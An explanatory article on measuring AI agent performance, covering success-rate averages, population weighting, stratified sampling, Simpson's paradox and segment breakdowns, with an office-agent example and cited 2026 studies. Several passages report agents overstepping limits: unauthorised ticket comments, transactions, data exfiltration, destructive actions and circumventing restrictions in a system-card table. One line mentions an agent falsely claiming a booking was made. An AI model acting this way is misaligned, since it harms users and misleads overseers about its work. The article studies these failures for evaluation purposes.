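# Reporting AI agent performance: averages, segments, tails and adversarial challenge sets

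## What an agent's success rate averages over

An AI agent is an AI system that carries out a task by taking a series of actions with tools. *AI Agent Systems* (Xu, 2026) describes the usual design as a language model that repeatedly observes its surroundings, plans, calls a tool such as a search engine or a calendar, and stores the result. Companies use agents to fix software, answer customers and do office work, and developers mostly report performance as a single success rate. An agent with a high success rate can still fail most of the time at one kind of task, for one group of users, or when someone tries to mislead it, because the rate is an average over all these cases.

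Anthropic's guide *Demystifying evals for AI agents* defines a task as a single test with defined inputs and success criteria. A run (Anthropic calls it a "trial") is one attempt by an agent at one task. The same agent can get different results on the same task because a language model's output varies from one run to the next. A grader is the logic that scores a run, and it can be code, another language model or a person. A careful grader checks the state of the world after the run, since an agent may say it has booked a flight when the airline's database has no reservation. The success rate is the share of runs that the grader passes.

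An agent's success rate depends on the model, the software that connects the model to its tools (the harness), and the grader. Anthropic reports that Claude Opus 4.5 first scored 42% on the CORE-Bench benchmark. A researcher then found several faults, including a grader that rejected 96.12 because the expected answer was 96.124991. With the faults fixed and a less restrictive harness, the model scored 95%.

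### The office agent

Suppose a company runs an "office agent" that handles 100,000 tasks a month for staff and customers.

| Kind of task | Share of tasks | Tasks a month | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Calendar and email | 70% | 70,000 | 98% |
| Drafting | 20% | 20,000 | 95% |
| Refunds | 9% | 9,000 | 90% |
| Account and permission changes | 1% | 1,000 | 40% |

These are the true rates over a month of real use, which no real company would know exactly. Any single figure for the whole agent depends on how much weight each row gets, and it will mislead somebody whatever the weights. An employee who only books meetings will find the agent a little better than the overall figure suggests, while an administrator who uses it to change permissions will see it fail six times in ten.

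### Four averages in one number

The overall success rate averages over the kinds of task in the table, and each row averages over different tasks of one kind. Moving one meeting and moving a recurring series are both calendar work, but an agent may be much better at one than the other.

The rate also averages over runs. An agent that succeeds in half of all its runs on ten tasks might always complete five of them and never the other five, or it might complete each of the ten about half the time. The owner of the first agent can stop giving it the five tasks it fails, but the second agent needs checking on every task. Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) make this one of their main objections to the mean success rate in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*. *New Report*, a February 2026 summary by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) of its statistical guide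 AI 800-3, gives a measured example from language models answering questions, rather than from agents. A group of models averaged roughly 83% both on word problems about small tables and on a test of logical validity. The models were less consistent on the same question in the logic test, while more of the variation on the table problems was between questions.

Random variation also affects the headline figure. *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus, 2026) tested three models with two harnesses and two settings for the randomness of the model's output, running each of the twelve combinations ten times on the 500 software-repair tasks of SWE-bench Verified. The best and worst scores for the same combination differed by 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points. One model averaged 23.9%, but its scores on individual runs ranged from 21.4% to 26.4%. Scores still varied between runs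 when the randomness setting was zero. Most papers report only one run per task, as Bjarnason and colleagues point out, so a claimed improvement of two or three points may be luck.

Success rates also average over users, who are easier to overlook because many tests have none. In *Lost in Simulation*, Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues (2026) asked people to complete retail tasks, such as returning an order, by chatting with a customer-service agent. The agent succeeded 45.2% of the time with participants in the United States, but that average described neither dialect group well. The rate was 50.6% for speakers of Standard American English and 39.4% for speakers of African American Vernacular English, falling to 33.4% for those in the latter group aged 55 or over. The dialect gap remained after the researchers adjusted for age, education, experience with AI and task difficulty. The exact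 rates deserve little weight now, because the agent ran on GPT-4o, a model from May 2024. The study also used only 18 tasks, which the researchers chose to span a range of difficulty, and the oldest group of African American Vernacular English speakers had just 22 members.

Newer models' success rates still depend on how a person phrases a request. In *Lost in the Request*, Chen, Dutt and colleagues (2026) used a language model to reword requests to email agents while keeping the required outcome fixed. On 90 email tasks from a benchmark of workplace tasks, the model gpt-5.6-terra scored 90.7% with the original wording. Indirect wording, which hinted at the request instead of stating it as a command, lowered the score by 10.7 points, and formal wording lowered it by 12.2. A casual tone made almost no difference. Because the rewrites are not a sample of how employees write, the results show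 that wording matters but not how much it affects success rates in a real workforce.

Finally, the rate counts all kinds of failure alike and can count some failures as successes. Chen and colleagues found that indirect and formal requests mainly made agents leave out required actions, with no clear rise in wrong ones. Omitted and wrong actions need different fixes, but a pass-or-fail score records both as failures. *Task Success Is Not Enough* (2026) describes 201 email, calendar and ticket tasks, close to the office agent's daily work, in which a grader checks whether the agent reached the goal and whether it changed anything the user had not authorised. Across 11 models, agents reached the goal in 89.2% of runs. In 12.8% of those successful runs, they also did something unauthorised, such as commenting on an internal ticket when the user had asked only for a reply to a customer.

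Part of that 12.8% comes from 45 deliberately ambiguous requests, where the correct response was to ask a question and the goal check had nothing to test. On the 156 clear requests, the share was 4.1%. Since the researchers built every task around a trap, neither figure is a rate for ordinary office use. The comparison between models is harder to dismiss. By success rate alone, DeepSeek V3.2 and GPT-5.4 were nearly tied (87.6% and 88.1%), but DeepSeek V3.2 made unauthorised changes in 23.9% of its runs and GPT-5.4 in 7.5%.

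### The target quantity

To judge whether a success rate is right, we first have to state its target quantity, the exact number in the world that the score is meant to estimate. Statisticians call this the estimand. In *Improving the Validity and Practical Usefulness of AI/ML Evaluations*, Binette and Reiter (2024) borrow the idea from clinical trial guidelines. Their version has four parts: the population, how the data are collected and handled, the measurement, and how the measurements are combined. They complain that evaluations too often stop at measurement and report a benchmark score without stating its target.

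For the office agent, the population might be every refund request that customers send in a month. The company must also decide how to treat requests that customers abandon halfway. It has to choose what to measure, such as whether the right sum reached the right account and nothing else changed, and how to combine the results, such as by taking the plain mean over requests. Changing any of these choices changes the true success rate. For example, if the company starts counting abandoned requests as failures, the success rate on refunds drops even though the agent behaves the same way.

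People often confuse an agent's score on a fixed list of tasks with its success rate over all the tasks it will meet. These are different quantities, even when a report uses the same percentage for both. NIST calls performance on the fixed list "benchmark accuracy" and performance over the wider population of similar questions "generalized accuracy". To estimate generalized accuracy, evaluators treat the tasks on the list as a sample of that population.

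Suppose the company draws 400 drafting tasks at random from its logs, runs the agent once on each and counts 380 successes, or 95%. Another random 400 would have given a slightly different count. A confidence interval is a range around the measured rate that accounts for this variation. The standard error here is √(0.95 × 0.05 / 400), or about 1.1 percentage points. The usual 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors to either side, from 92.9% to 97.1%. If the company repeated this many times, about 95 in 100 of the intervals would contain the true success rate for drafting.

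Suppose the agent is perfectly consistent, so that it always completes those 380 tasks and always fails the other 20. Its score on the list is then exactly 95%, and rerunning the list would add no information. The interval for drafting in general stays as wide as it was, and only more tasks can narrow it. Real agents fall somewhere between perfect consistency and pure chance, but their intervals are still wider for the general population of tasks than for the list. In a study of 22 language models on a benchmark of hard science questions, NIST found that two models can differ clearly on the benchmark itself even when the data cannot establish a difference on similar questions in general.

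A confidence interval accounts only for chance variation in which tasks were sampled. It does not correct for tasks drawn from outside the population of interest, as test tasks often are. Anthropic advises teams to begin with 20 to 50 simple tasks taken from real failures. It also recommends keeping one collection of tasks that the agent struggles with, to guide improvement, and another that it should pass nearly every time, to catch new faults. This is sound engineering, but it means that the same agent can correctly score low on one collection and near 100% on the other on the same day, and neither score estimates its success rate in use. Challenge sets, whose tasks developers select because systems are likely to fail them, are the extreme case of tests that do not represent ordinary use.

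In many agent tests, a second language model plays the customer, so the success rate also depends on that model. When Seshadri and colleagues changed only the model in that role, the same agent's success rate ranged from 67.0% to 75.9%. *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (2026) compares 31 simulated users with 451 people on the same 165 tasks. The simulated users volunteered more information at the start and objected less often when a conversation went wrong. Anyone who wants to apply a success rate from simulated users to real customers has to check it with them.

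### Different questions, different numbers

People need different measures of the office agent's performance depending on what they want to know. The manager who plans next month's staffing wants to know how often the agent fails in use, so he needs a rate over all 100,000 tasks. The administrator wants to know which users it fails, and needs a separate rate for each kind of task or user. A finance director is more likely to ask how serious the failures are as well as how many there are, because a misspelt greeting and a refund of ten times the right amount each count as one failure. Anyone who wants to leave the agent running overnight needs to know how consistently it handles the same task, which only repeated runs can show. The security team wants to know how it performs when someone is trying to break it. Ordinary requests may contain very few attacks, so even a year of good results on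 them might not show this.

Rabanser and colleagues propose replacing the single success rate with twelve measures under four headings: consistency between runs, robustness to changed wording or faulty tools, predictability (whether the agent's stated confidence matches its results) and safety (how severe the failures are). They tested 15 models on two benchmarks and found that recent gains in accuracy had brought only small gains in reliability, which is good evidence that a rising success rate doesn't show that the other qualities have improved as much. Their measures cover natural variation and accidental faults but not deliberate attacks, so the security team would need a further test.

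### How companies evaluate agents in practice

*Measuring Agents in Production* (Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues, 2026) gives the fullest account of how companies evaluate agents. It reports interviews with 20 teams and a survey of 306 practitioners, conducted between April and November 2025. Its main results draw on the interviews and the 86 survey responses about systems in production or pilot use. Human review of outputs was the most common evaluation method, used by 74% of the 31 respondents who described their methods. 52% used a language model as a judge and 42% used fixed rules; respondents could name several methods. Only 39% of respondents compared their agent with existing software or with people doing the job unaided.

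Fifteen of the 20 interviewed teams had no benchmark set, partly because many tasks are hard to grade. A team whose agent handled insurance approvals, for example, learned of mistakes only later, through financial losses or delays for patients. The 15 teams relied instead on user feedback, monitoring of the live system and A/B tests, which give two versions of an agent to different users and compare the results. The other five had built their own sets, mostly from existing logs, test cases and support tickets.

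Pan and colleagues recruited largely through their own professional networks and do not present their percentages as fixed estimates for the industry. But a smaller survey in *AlphaEval* (2026) is consistent with their findings. Of the 27 companies with AI products it covered, 17 had low confidence that a model update improved their product, and seven had no explicit evaluation criteria.

Close supervision also changes what live success rates measure. In 68% of the deployed systems that Pan and colleagues surveyed, the agent took at most ten steps before a person intervened. Where that person corrects mistakes, the success rate customers experience measures the combined performance of the agent and its supervisor, and it may fall if the supervisor is removed.

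Live monitoring observes the right population of requests, which a test list may not. However, Anthropic notes that real requests arrive without a correct answer attached, and that complaints are sparse and lean towards severe problems. The office agent's owner could see in the logs that 1,000 requests for account and permission changes came in last month, but somebody would have to check the results to learn that most of them failed.

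## Population-weighted averages

The office agent's logs show how many tasks of each kind arrive, and people who check a sample of the results can estimate how often the agent succeeds at each kind. A population-weighted average combines the two. It is a success rate in which each kind of task counts in proportion to its share of real use. Each kind is a segment, meaning a subset of tasks or users with some stated property in common. The formula is

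overall success rate = w₁p₁ + w₂p₂ + … + wₙpₙ

where w is a segment's share of use, p is its success rate, and the shares add up to 1. For the office agent this gives

(0.70 × 98%) + (0.20 × 95%) + (0.09 × 90%) + (0.01 × 40%) = 96.1%

The manager who plans staffing can therefore expect about 3,900 failures in a month of 100,000 tasks. Account and permission changes contribute only 0.4 points to the average, so it would still be 95.7% if the agent failed every one of them. If the four segments counted equally, the average would be 80.75%, which would be the right figure for a company where employees requested permission changes as often as they booked meetings.

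### The weights inside a benchmark score

A benchmark score is usually the plain mean over a list of tasks, so each segment's weight is its share of the list. For the office agent, the expected score would be about 80.75% on a list with 50 tasks of each of the four kinds, and about 96.1% on a list with 140, 40, 18 and 2 tasks of those kinds.

In *How Well Does Agent Development Reflect Real-World Work?*, Wang, Vijayvargiya and colleagues (2026) examined the mix of work in 43 agent benchmarks with 72,342 tasks. They used a language model to match a sample of the tasks to a US government catalogue of occupations. The tasks were heavily concentrated in computing and mathematics, a field with 7.6% of US employment. Management made up 1.4% of the matched examples and legal work 0.3%, although the researchers classed 88% of management work and 70% of legal work as digital. They attributed the imbalance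 largely to benchmark developers favouring work that is easy to specify and check.

The benchmarks also differ widely in size. Three of the 43 (ColBench, WorkArena and WebShop) contain 49,104 tasks, about two-thirds of the total, and would dominate a plain mean over all tasks. Wang and colleagues sampled tasks from the large benchmarks because some contained many that were very similar.

Employment is a reasonable guide to the work that agents might do one day, but a poor guide to what they do now. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) found that software engineering made up nearly half of the agent tool calls through the company's public API, according to The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else*. *How are AI agents used?* (2026), a study of 177,000 tools that developers have published for agents, found that 67% were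 for software development and IT. Benchmarks full of programming tasks therefore look much less lopsided when compared with present use than with employment.

Counts of published tools don't measure use, however. Finance and business management accounted for 18% of the tools in that study but only 5% of downloads. Downloads are also only a rough measure of use, because people install tools in bundles and the researchers had to assume that people used every tool in a bundle equally.

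Generalized accuracy, as NIST uses the term, is accuracy on questions similar to those in the test set, so estimating it does not correct the weights. If half the test questions are about programming, then half of that larger population of similar questions is too, whatever share of a deployed system's real requests are about programming.

Some researchers therefore build benchmarks from production work. *AlphaEval* contains 94 tasks from seven companies, such as shortlisting job applicants or finding the cheapest set of circuit boards that meets a specification. The researchers spent about a month with each company, and experts in each field supplied or checked the reference answers. This makes the individual tasks realistic, but not their proportions, because the researchers and companies negotiated which parts of the work could stand alone as tests rather than sampling tasks at random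 from the companies' logs.

### What the weights should count

The office agent's 96.1% success rate is an average over tasks, but the company could average over users instead. Suppose 2,000 employees send all the calendar and drafting work, 45 tasks each, while 9,000 customers ask for one refund each and another 1,000 people ask for one account change each. The agent succeeds on 97.3% of an average employee's tasks. Averaged over all 12,000 users, the rate is 87.1%, because three-quarters of users are customers with a single refund.

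Weighting tasks by the time a person would need for them gives a different success rate. If a calendar task takes 2 minutes, a draft 30, a refund 10 and an account change 20, drafting makes up 71% of the working time and the weighted success rate is 93.7%. This assumes the agent does as well on long drafts as on short ones. If it fails more often on long ones, the true rate is lower.

The right unit depends on who will use the number and for what. A manager who must assign someone to look into each failure should count tasks. If staff have to redo the failed work from scratch, hours are more useful. A product team worried about losing customers should count users.

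In real data, the choice of unit can matter even more. *The Shift to Agentic AI* (Johnston, Holtz and colleagues, 2026) compares use of ChatGPT with use of Codex, OpenAI's agent for programming and other computer work. Over a 28-day period ending in June 2026, 17.3% of active users on business accounts used Codex, but Codex produced 63.3% of the output tokens (the small units of text a model generates). On personal accounts, fewer than 1% of users used Codex, but it produced 16.5% of the tokens. A combined success rate for the two products on business accounts would mostly describe Codex if weighted by tokens and ChatGPT if weighted by users.

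Assigning each person a single type can also leave part of their work out of the average. Johnston and colleagues labelled each Codex user by the kind of request that person made most often. Someone who asked for code six times and documents four times would count only as a developer, so an average weighted by these types would leave out the document requests.

*AlphaEval* lets readers compare several weightings on the same results. Its overall score is the plain mean of six domain scores. The researchers also estimated how many hours a person would need for the tasks in each domain. The best of the 14 combinations they tested was Claude Opus 4.6 running in Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent.

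| Domain | Tasks | Hours of human work | Score out of 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human resources | 11 | 39 | 35.9 |
| Finance and investment | 22 | 803 | 70.4 |
| Procurement and operations | 23 | 236 | 83.4 |
| Software engineering | 11 | 946 | 71.0 |
| Healthcare and life sciences | 16 | 154 | 50.1 |
| Technology research | 11 | 242 | 75.8 |

The official score, which weights every domain equally, is 64.4. Weighting every task equally raises it to 66.8, and weighting by hours raises it to 70.6. Weighting by what the work would cost in wages and benefits gives 71.6, using the midpoints of the researchers' estimates. Most of the difference comes from human resources and healthcare, the agent's two weakest domains, which make up a third of the official score but only 8% of the hours. *AlphaEval* argues for equal weights because an agent ready for production needs to be competent in every domain.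 This makes sense for a buyer who wants one agent for everything, but for a recruitment firm only the human resources score of 35.9 is relevant.

Weights can also change which agent ranks higher. When all domains count equally, Opus 4.6 in Codex beats Gemini 3 Pro in Claude Code by 53.45 to 50.78. Measured by the estimated value of the work, Gemini 3 Pro is slightly ahead ($89,000 to $133,000 versus $86,000 to $129,000) because it does better at software and finance. Neither ranking alone justifies a purchase, because the gap in value is about 3% and the dollar figures depend on a language model's time estimates. Experts then corrected those estimates heavily, cutting the one for software engineering from 2,458 hours to 946.

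### Sampling rare segments more heavily

If the company can check 2,000 runs, a simple random sample would contain about 1,400 calendar and email tasks and only 20 account changes. The standard error of the overall rate would be √(0.961 × 0.039 / 2,000), or 0.43 percentage points. For account changes it would be √(0.4 × 0.6 / 20), or about 11 points, so the measured rate could easily come out at 30% or 50%.

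The company can instead draw 500 tasks at random from each segment and weight the results back. Each sampled task then stands for the segment's monthly total divided by 500. If the samples happened to match the true rates exactly, the calculation would look like this:

| Kind of task | Sampled | Passed | Real tasks per sampled task | Estimated successes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Calendar and email | 500 | 490 | 140 | 68,600 |
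| Drafting | 500 | 475 | 40 | 19,000 |
| Refunds | 500 | 450 | 18 | 8,100 |
| Account and permission changes | 500 | 200 | 2 | 400 |

The last column adds up to 96,100 successes in 100,000 tasks, or 96.1%. This method, called the Horvitz–Thompson estimator, weights each sampled item by one divided by its chance of selection. Without the weights, the success rate would be 1,615 passes out of 2,000, or 80.75%.

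The standard error of the weighted rate is the square root of the sum of w²p(1 − p)/500 over the four segments, or 0.50 points. This is slightly higher than the 0.43 points from a random sample, but the standard error for account changes falls from about 11 points to 2.2. For a company that cares about account changes, that improvement is well worth the small loss of precision in the overall estimate.

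If the company wanted only the overall rate, the most precise split would make each segment's sample proportional to w√(p(1 − p)), its share of use multiplied by how much its results vary. This gives about 1,130 calendar and email tasks, 503 drafts, 311 refunds and 56 account changes, with a standard error of 0.39 points. Account changes still get nearly three times as many checks as they would in a random sample. To work out this split, the company needs a rough idea of the success rates, which a small pilot can provide.

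Sampling by segment helps most when success rates differ sharply between segments. *A Framework for Efficient Model Evaluation* (2024) reports a tenfold gain in precision over plain averaging on one image-recognition dataset, but only modest gains on another.

Automatic grading can make a small budget go further. *Stratified Prediction-Powered Inference for Hybrid Language Model Evaluation* (Fisch, Maynez and colleagues, 2024) combines many automatic grades with a few human ones, segment by segment. Suppose a language model grades a large sample of refunds and passes 94% of them, and people who check 200 of those refunds find its pass rate four percentage points too high. The corrected estimate is 90%. Correcting each segment separately helps when the automatic grader is, for example, lenient with refunds but strict with drafts.

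Weighting back works only if every task has some chance of being selected and the company knows that chance. Suppose a tester fills the calendar quota with 500 tasks that users complained about, and the agent passes 60% of them. Each one still counts as 140 tasks, so the overall estimate drops to 69.5% even though the agent is no worse. Reweighting can't fix this sample, because nobody knows how much more likely users were to complain about a failed task. The same problem arises when a developer picks tasks because they look difficult.

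The shares of use need checking as well. If some account changes are logged as email, and account changes really make up 2% of use, the true overall rate is 95.5%. This 0.6-point error is larger than the standard error, which is calculated as if the shares were exact.

### When every segment improves and the average falls

Suppose the company releases a new version of the office agent that is one point better at every kind of task. Administrators start to use it more, and account changes grow from 1% to 10% of all tasks.

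| Kind of task | Old share | Old success rate | New share | New success rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Calendar and email | 70% | 98% | 61% | 99% |
| Drafting | 20% | 95% | 20% | 96% |
| Refunds | 9% | 90% | 9% | 91% |
| Account and permission changes | 1% | 40% | 10% | 41% |
| Overall | | 96.1% | | 91.9% |

The overall rate falls by 4.2 points even though the agent has improved in every segment. This reversal, known as Simpson's paradox, happens here because a larger share of the work now falls in the segment where the agent is weakest.

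To compare the two versions, the company should hold the weights fixed. At the old shares, the new version scores 97.1% and the old version 96.1%. At the new shares, they score 91.9% and 90.9%. The improvement is one point either way, and the change in the mix of tasks lowered both versions' scores by 5.2 points.

The choice of weights can also change which version scores better. A version that was one point better at email and ten points worse at account changes would score 0.6 points higher overall with the old shares and 0.4 points lower with the new ones. In that case, the company should choose according to the mix it expects in the coming months, and publish the segment rates so that others can apply their own weights.

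The 91.9% is still the right number for planning because, at the same volume of work, the manager will face about 8,100 failures a month instead of 3,900, even though the agent has improved.

The way people use an agent can change substantially within months. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) classified about 400,000 interactive Claude Code sessions. Between October 2025 and April 2026, the share spent fixing broken code fell from 33% to 19%, while the share spent operating software rose from 14% to 21%. The combined share for writing and data analysis rose from about 10% to 20%. Average success rates for October and April would therefore cover different mixtures of work.

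Fixed weights cannot correct for changes inside a segment. Anthropic estimated that the market value of the typical code-fixing task rose by about 32% over the same period. If the more valuable tasks were also harder, a comparison of April's fixes with October's would understate the agent's progress. Running both versions on the same tasks is safer, for example by rerunning recent real conversations on the new model.

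The mix of users can shift too. Johnston and colleagues found that Codex was growing faster among people who were not developers. Based on Anthropic's figures for Claude Code, such a shift would lower the average only slightly. People in software occupations reached "verified success" in about 30% of sessions, compared with about 26% for people in other occupations. Verified success requires hard evidence, such as passing tests.

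Inexperience with the task made a bigger difference. The success rate was 15% for novices and 28% to 33% for users with at least intermediate expertise. If novices rose from a tenth to three-tenths of sessions, and everyone else succeeded 30% of the time, the average would fall from 28.5% to 25.5% with no change in the agent. The real effect of inexperience may be smaller, because Anthropic used a model to judge both expertise and success from the same transcript, and a session that goes badly may make the user look less expert.

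### Missing traffic and new uses

A population-weighted average describes only recorded traffic. Anthropic's study excludes non-interactive use, where software rather than a person starts the agent, though it reports that such use makes up a substantial share of activity. Its success rates also leave out the 7.7% of sessions that had no clear goal.

The office agent's owner can at least work out how much missing traffic could matter. Suppose a tenth of all tasks never reach the logs because some customers have opted out of data collection. If the agent succeeds on 96.1% of the recorded tasks and the results of the rest are unknown, the overall rate could be between 86.5% and 96.5%. The extremes are unlikely, but this range is much wider than the sampling error of half a point.

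Failures can drive users away. If administrators lose patience and go back to changing permissions by hand, 1,000 requests a month disappear from the logs, and the overall success rate rises from 96.1% to 96.7% although the agent has not improved. A drop in requests in a weak segment is therefore a reason to ask users why they left.

Before launch, a company has no production traffic from which to calculate the weights. It can estimate them from a pilot or from the work staff do by hand, but people often find other uses for a new tool. OpenAI originally designed Codex for software development, but Johnston and colleagues found that people also used it to draft documents, analyse data and coordinate communication. Codex's weekly users increased more than fivefold between January and June 2026, so weights from the start of the year would describe a much smaller group of users.

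A use that nobody foresaw has no tasks in the test set, so it gets a weight of zero, however common it becomes. To catch such uses, the company can keep a segment for tasks that fit nowhere else, check a random sample of those tasks every month, and split off a new segment when one kind of task becomes common.

The definition of success can also change. Several of the companies behind *AlphaEval* raised their quality standards during the study as agents improved. A company that does the same should regrade a sample of its old runs by the new standard before comparing this year's average with last year's.

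## Segment breakdowns and failures that an average hides

Account and permission changes make up 1% of the office agent's tasks but 15% of its failures, or 600 of the 3,900 a month. The overall success rate doesn't show this. It can rise while account changes get worse, for example if an update lifts the success rate on calendar and email tasks from 98% to 99% but cuts the rate on account changes from 40% to 10%.

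| Kind of task | Tasks a month | Failures before | Failures after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Calendar and email | 70,000 | 1,400 | 700 |
| Drafting | 20,000 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Refunds | 9,000 | 900 | 900 |
| Account and permission changes | 1,000 | 600 | 900 |
| All tasks | 100,000 | 3,900 | 3,500 |

The overall success rate rises from 96.1% to 96.5%, so a company that watches only this figure would release the update, and nine in ten account changes would then fail. *Basics of Disaggregated Analysis*, from the documentation for the model comparison tool Responsible AI Tracker, warns that an update meant to raise overall accuracy can introduce new failures for some groups, and recommends comparing versions group by group.

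### The argument for a breakdown

The argument has four steps:

1. A segment can move the overall success rate by no more than its share of use.
2. The same overall rate is therefore compatible with very different success rates in a small segment.
3. Some decisions depend on the success rate in a particular segment.
4. For those decisions the overall rate is not enough, and somebody has to measure the segment itself.

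The first two steps are arithmetic. An office agent with an overall rate of 96.1% could complete every account change if its rate on calendar and email was 97.1%, or none of them if that rate was 98.6%. Few people would notice the difference between those two calendar and email rates in a busy month. The dispute is over whether real decisions depend on a segment's own rate.

### When the average is enough

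Suppose every failure costs the company $10 of somebody's time, and the costs simply add up. The monthly cost is then the number of tasks times the failure rate times $10. The update cuts it from $39,000 to $35,000, because the 700 fewer failures in calendar and email outweigh the 300 extra failures in account changes. The company would therefore be wrong to reject the update because of account changes.

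On this view, a breakdown adds nothing and may do harm, because it draws engineers to the segment with the worst percentage. Before the update, a perfect fix for account changes would have prevented 600 failures a month, while a one-percentage-point improvement in calendar and email prevents 700. Breakdowns also cost money to produce, and every extra segment is another chance for random variation to look like a problem.

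This reasoning is valid, but it applies only to choosing between versions of the whole agent. The company can also take one kind of task away from the agent. If a success saves $5 and a failure costs $10, the average task is worth about $4.40, but each account change loses $4. Giving account changes back to staff would save $4,000 a month. The company could not have found this saving from the overall rate, even though every failure costs the same in this example.

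Some failures cost far more than others. A failed permission change might leave a former employee with access to the payroll. The update causes 700 fewer failures in calendar and email tasks but 300 more in account changes, so it does net harm if a failed account change costs more than 2.3 times as much as a failed calendar or email task. At $200 per failed account change and $10 per failed calendar or email task, the company loses an extra $53,000 a month.

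Some organisations also set minimum standards. If a security policy requires 95% of permission changes to be correct, the agent falls far short before and after the update, and no improvement in booking meetings can make up for that.

The total number of failures also doesn't show who experiences them. Suppose 20 administrators make all the account changes, 50 each per month. The update raises each administrator's monthly failures from 30 to 45. For the 2,000 employees who send calendar and email tasks, monthly failures fall from about 0.7 each to 0.35. The total falls, but most people would hesitate to spare each of those employees about one failure every three months if it meant that 90% of the administrators' account changes failed.

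Failures cluster on particular people in real use. Ren and Ahn (2026), in *Closed-Loop Agent Evaluation*, analysed 8,537 requests from 1,136 users of SharpInsight, a business-analysis agent that they operate. The agent failed to deliver a proper answer to 3.6% of requests, and 10.3% of users had at least one failure. That is roughly 307 failures among 117 people, or between two and three each on average. Some of the clustering arises because heavy users make more requests and so meet more failures.

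### Putting the costs into the weights

Someone who prefers a single figure can reply that unequal costs call for a different average rather than a breakdown. With w and p as in the population-weighted average, and c as the cost of a failure in each segment,

expected cost per task = w₁c₁(1 − p₁) + w₂c₂(1 − p₂) + … + wₙcₙ(1 − pₙ)

If a failed account change costs $200 and any other failure costs $10, the update raises the expected cost per task from $1.53 to $2.06, so the single figure now correctly shows that the old version is better.

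Weighting failures by their cost accounts for unequal costs if somebody knows what they are. The calculation requires the failure rate in each segment, so a company that reports a weighted average already has the breakdown, whether or not it shares it. Outside readers have good reason to ask for the breakdown because their costs differ. A buyer who would never let an agent touch permissions should set the cost of a permissions failure to zero, while a bank might set it at thousands of dollars.

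The formula cannot enforce minimum standards for each segment, because in a weighted sum a large enough gain in one segment can offset a loss in another. Repeated harm to the same person is also hard to include. If an administrator's fortieth failure in a month does more damage than the first, the damage from each failure depends on how many that person has already had. The company could instead estimate the total damage to each person over the month, but it would then have to break the results down by person.

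The average is therefore enough for someone who faces one all-or-nothing choice, knows how much harm each failure does, and is willing to let gains in one segment offset any losses in another. A manager choosing between two versions of a meeting scheduler may well meet these conditions, but a company deciding what an agent may do with its customers' money usually doesn't.

### A breakdown in a developer's report

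OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) breaks down results for tasks similar to the office agent's. OpenAI gave its models work in realistic email, messaging, browsing and sales applications and measured how often they caused an unintended outcome. It tested them with and without a confirmation policy, which is a set of instructions on when the agent must ask the user for approval. Users get the policy by default. The table gives the percentages for GPT-6 Astra and an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol.

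| Unintended outcome | Sol, no policy | Sol, with policy | Astra, no policy | Astra, with policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Overall | 18.8 | 8.0 | 3.4 | 3.0 |
| Unauthorised transactions | 38.0 | 7.4 | 6.8 | 4.3 |
| Data exfiltration (leaking private data) | 14.1 | 8.8 | 4.3 | 4.5 |
| Unauthorised external communication | 12.9 | 8.4 | 1.7 | 1.4 |
| Security weakening | 8.1 | 1.9 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Destructive action | 2.9 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
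| Service disruption | 0.8 | 1.0 | 0.0 | 0.3 |
| Circumventing restrictions | 0.4 | 0.2 | 0.0 | 0.0 |

Without the policy, Sol's overall rate was 18.8%, but its rate for unauthorised transactions was 38.0%. OpenAI made the tasks adversarial, with ambiguous instructions and easily confused files, so neither figure estimates how often Sol makes unauthorised purchases in ordinary offices. OpenAI may also have set harder traps for transactions than for data leaks, which could contribute to the gap between transactions and other outcomes.

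Comparisons within one row are safer. The policy cut Sol's unauthorised transactions by about four-fifths but its data exfiltration by less than two-fifths. The overall fall from 18.8% to 8.0% does not show this difference. With the policy on, data exfiltration becomes Sol's worst category, so a buyer looking for the agent's main weakness should check results for the configuration that users get.

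The policy lowers Astra's overall rate from 3.4% to 3.0%, while data exfiltration rises from 4.3% to 4.5% and service disruption from zero to 0.3%. The pattern resembles the office agent's update, but these two increases may well be noise, because they are tiny and the table does not give the number of tasks in each category.

### Choosing the segments

*Designing Disaggregated Evaluations of AI Systems* (Barocas, Krones and colleagues, 2021) points out that reporting performance by group is simple in concept but requires many choices, some of which change the results. The paper recommends documenting those choices and the reasons for them. For example, if the company merges the office agent's refunds and account changes into one segment called "customer operations", the report shows a success rate of 85% for that segment and no longer shows the 40%.

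The company should choose its segments before it sees any results, because afterwards somebody can nearly always find a grouping that makes the agent look good or bad. It should also define them by properties known before the agent starts work, such as the kind of task, the language, the tools required or the amount of money involved. It can then act on what it finds, for example by sending all refunds above $1,000 to a person.

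In SharpInsight, the agent's normal mode had an average failure rate of 3.6%, but answers that arrived within 5 seconds failed 38.7% of the time, compared with 0.0% to 0.2% for answers that took between 10 and 120 seconds. This difference is hard to interpret because the speed may result from the failure, since an agent that breaks down at the start and returns an empty message does so quickly. Ren and Ahn propose retrying empty and truncated answers as one fix, which suggests that this explains at least part of the pattern. They do not report how many answers arrived within 5 seconds, so the share of all failures that occurred in that group is unknown.

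If speed is only a symptom of failure, slowing the agent down would not help. The software could still use response time to flag suspiciously fast answers and retry them before the user sees them. Other segments in the same study are more useful for deciding which work to give the agent, because the company can identify them in advance. Requests for long reports failed 8.0% of the time, and prompts of one to five characters failed 7.3%. Ren and Ahn propose asking users to clarify very short prompts before the agent starts a report. All these rates may be too low, because the detection rules caught only about a third of the failures that a closer reading found.

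The breakdown also depends on which requests it includes. Ren and Ahn removed 16.1% of the recorded turns because they came from an internal test account or from people clicking on suggested prompts. The system had stored reports for the suggested prompts, so only 0.2% of those reports failed to complete, compared with 7.9% for real requests. Including the removed turns would have made report writing look more reliable than it was for users.

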